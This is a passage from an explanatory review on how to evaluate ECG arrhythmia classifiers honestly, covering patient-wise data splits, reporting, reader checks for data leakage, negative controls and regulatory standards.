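| Choice of settings | Compare designs in five patient-wise folds | Nothing |
| Rare classes | Weight the classes, or augment the training part of each fold | Nothing, so that every beat stays as recorded |
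| Final training | Train on all 22 people with the chosen settings | Nothing |
| Test | Nothing | Run the final network once |

The final training has no validation patients left to show when to stop. A simple solution is to train for the average number of passes that worked best in the five folds.

The inner folds have the same weaknesses as the database. Record 208 supplies 90% of the F beats in DS1, so the network has only about 40 F beats to learn from when that record's fold is held out. Settings should therefore be chosen using the F1 scores for S and V beats. Even these are shaky, because 41% of the S beats in DS1 come from record 209. When one design beats another by a small margin in the inner loop, the difference will often be luck, so the simpler design is a reasonable choice.

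If the program takes beat positions from the cardiologists' marks, the score measures only classification, but a real device would also miss beats or find false ones. If the program compares each gap between beats with the average for the whole recording, it uses beats that come later, which is fine for analysing a finished recording but impossible for a live monitor.

The most useful result to publish is the full table of correct classes against predicted classes, because readers can calculate the other measures from it. The paper should then give the recall, precision and F1 for each class, the overall accuracy, and the 89% accuracy that the "always normal" program would score. It should also give results for each recording, so that readers can see how much depends on record 232, and state how many designs the researcher compared. The researcher can add a second set of figures that includes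 record 202 for comparison with older studies.

Prakash and colleagues recommend that papers report patient-wise results as the main ones and include beat-wise results only as a clearly labelled extra. The beat-wise score can be useful because its gap from the patient-wise score shows how much a network gains when the same patients appear in the training and test data.

DS2 is no longer a fresh test because two decades of papers have reported which designs do well on it, so the final step is a test on other databases. Prakash and colleagues list INCART and the MIT-BIH Supraventricular Arrhythmia Database as the most used after the main one. The supraventricular database would be especially valuable because three-quarters of the S beats in DS2 come from one woman. INCART has 257 measurements per second instead of 360, so the researcher has to convert its recordings first, using a method fixed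 in advance.

### Checks for readers of a published paper

Readers usually can't rerun a study, but they can check several things from the text and tables. None of the checks is enough alone.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients, or the record numbers, on each side | A beat-wise split, or a paper that never mentions patients | One person under two numbers, or a generator that trained on everyone |
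| Number of test beats in each class | Artificial beats, a balanced test set or mislabelled classes | A random beat-wise split, which keeps the natural proportions |
| Accuracy of always answering "normal" | A score that shows no skill | Leakage, which lifts the score well above the baseline |
| Recall for S and F beats | Leakage that a high accuracy hides | Leakage in tasks with one label per patient, such as heart attack detection |
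| Confidence intervals based on patients | A lead that may be luck | Any leak, because the interval then surrounds an inflated score |
| Negative controls | Several kinds of false success, depending on the control | Anything the control was not designed for |

The standard split has known totals, so class counts are easy to compare. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* gives 3,208 S beats and 2,043 V beats for DS2, while the usual counts are 1,837 and 3,221. These numbers would make sense if the text swapped the two classes, since the paper counts escape beats as S, which would raise the usual 1,837 by roughly 200. This is probably only a slip in the description, but a reader comparing the paper's S scores with those of other papers needs to know which class they refer to.

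Silva and colleagues describe a paper in which Ribeiro's group built a network small enough for a wearable device. The group balanced its dataset by oversampling and reported 99.6% accuracy, with recall above 99% for every class. Silva's team point out that the group did not use the patient-wise split. A reader could have suspected this from the recalls alone, since even Li's much larger system found only 32% of the S beats in DS2.

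The baseline of always answering "normal" is useful for comparing two scores from one study. Silva and colleagues also describe a network by Xing's group that was 98.26% accurate with a random 70:30 split and 92.07% accurate on new patients, a drop of about six points. The baseline scores about 83% on the whole database and 89% on DS2. If the group used DS2 for the second test, the network's lead over the baseline shrank from about 15 points to three.

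A high recall does not prove leakage, since a better network could one day find 90% of the S beats in new patients. A study that reports such a recall should list the record numbers in its training and test sets, and ideally publish its code.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that a sound method should fail. In the random-label test for heart attack detection, for example, a network should not be able to predict diagnoses assigned at random. Zare combined several such controls to test five large networks that other groups had pretrained on EEG recordings.

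The first control compares the pretrained network with simple measurements of the signal, such as the power in different frequency bands. On 1,187 recordings from a Korean dementia study, the simple measurements reached an AUC of 0.734, while the five networks scored between 0.527 and 0.677. An ECG study could use the gaps between beats and the width of the QRS complex as its simple measurements, and the network's size is justified only if it beats them.

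Another control replaces the pretrained weights with random ones. On the Korean data, one network scored 0.667 with random weights and 0.570 with its pretrained weights, so the pretraining had not helped. In the seizure test, pretrained weights scored higher than random ones, 0.793 to 0.691.

The label control shuffles the diagnoses and retrains the final classifier. Zare did this 100 times each for the seizure test and for several dementia tests, though not for the Korean data. In the seizure test, the AUC averaged 0.502 and hardly varied between shuffles. In the dementia tests, which shuffled one diagnosis per person among a few dozen people, the average was also close to 0.5, but the standard deviation was between 0.07 and 0.11. A single shuffled run could therefore score 0.6 by chance, so a researcher who ran only one might see a leak where there was none, or miss a real one.

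Zare also scrambled the labels while adapting a network to a new task, to test whether the gain depended on correct labels. The scores with correct and scrambled labels were nearly identical, 0.8397 and 0.8392 on one task. But the two sets of runs had different training schedules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To show that an ECG network recognises patients, researchers have to shuffle labels by patient rather than by beat. A network with random weights would probably do well in a beat-wise test, because even untrained layers pass the shape of a patient's waves to the classifier. A small performance gap between random and pretrained weights could therefore indicate leakage rather than useless pretraining. Zare kept people separate between the training and test sets wherever the data identified them, so the controls could be used to test other explanations.

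Controls also can't show that a classifier will work elsewhere. In Zare's study, every network's output distinguished recordings from two datasets with an AUC of 1.000. This could be due to differences in equipment, patients or data preparation, which the test can't separate.

### Reporting standards and regulators

Reporting standards require researchers to describe how they split their data but do not usually prescribe a method. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should report how they used the data, including whether they partitioned it. They should also report every step of model building, such as tuning, and explain why and how they made any correction for rare classes, including any recalibration afterwards. Researchers who described a random split of heartbeats could satisfy these items and still report an inflated score, but readers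 would know how the data were split.

In their reviews, Mrak and colleagues used PROBAST, which rates the risk of bias in prediction models, while Nazareth and colleagues and Lemoine and colleagues each adapted QUADAS-2, a general tool for studies of diagnostic tests. Nazareth's team counted the separation of training and test data as adequate only if a study explicitly kept all of a patient's ECGs in the same set or used one ECG per patient. If a study with repeated ECGs did not report this, they rated the risk as unclear. This rule distinguishes poor reporting from proven leakage, which Brookshire's team did not fully do.

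The American testing standard for heartbeat classifiers, EC57, does not specify how to split data into training and test sets, but medical device regulators go further. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*. Under its principle on independent test data, developers should consider every source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, data acquisition and sites. Read literally, this covers having the same patient in both sets, using the same recorder for both, and testing at the hospital that supplied the training data. The principles are not binding, and they apply to companies that develop devices, whereas most papers on the MIT-BIH database never reach a regulator.

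Journals and software may therefore have more influence on these papers. Intharah and colleagues found that good practices spread among SMOTE studies when a tool made them easy and reviewers came to expect them. The share of studies without a significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021, after a widely cited guide and a software package made these tests simple. Tuning inside the training data had no such support and did not spread. ECG databases can provide the same support for patient-wise splits. PTB-XL comes with ten ready-made folds that keep each patient's recordings together, so researchers who use them avoid patient overlap without extra work. The ready-made MIT-BIH file on Kaggle has no patient column, which makes a beat-wise split the easy choice.
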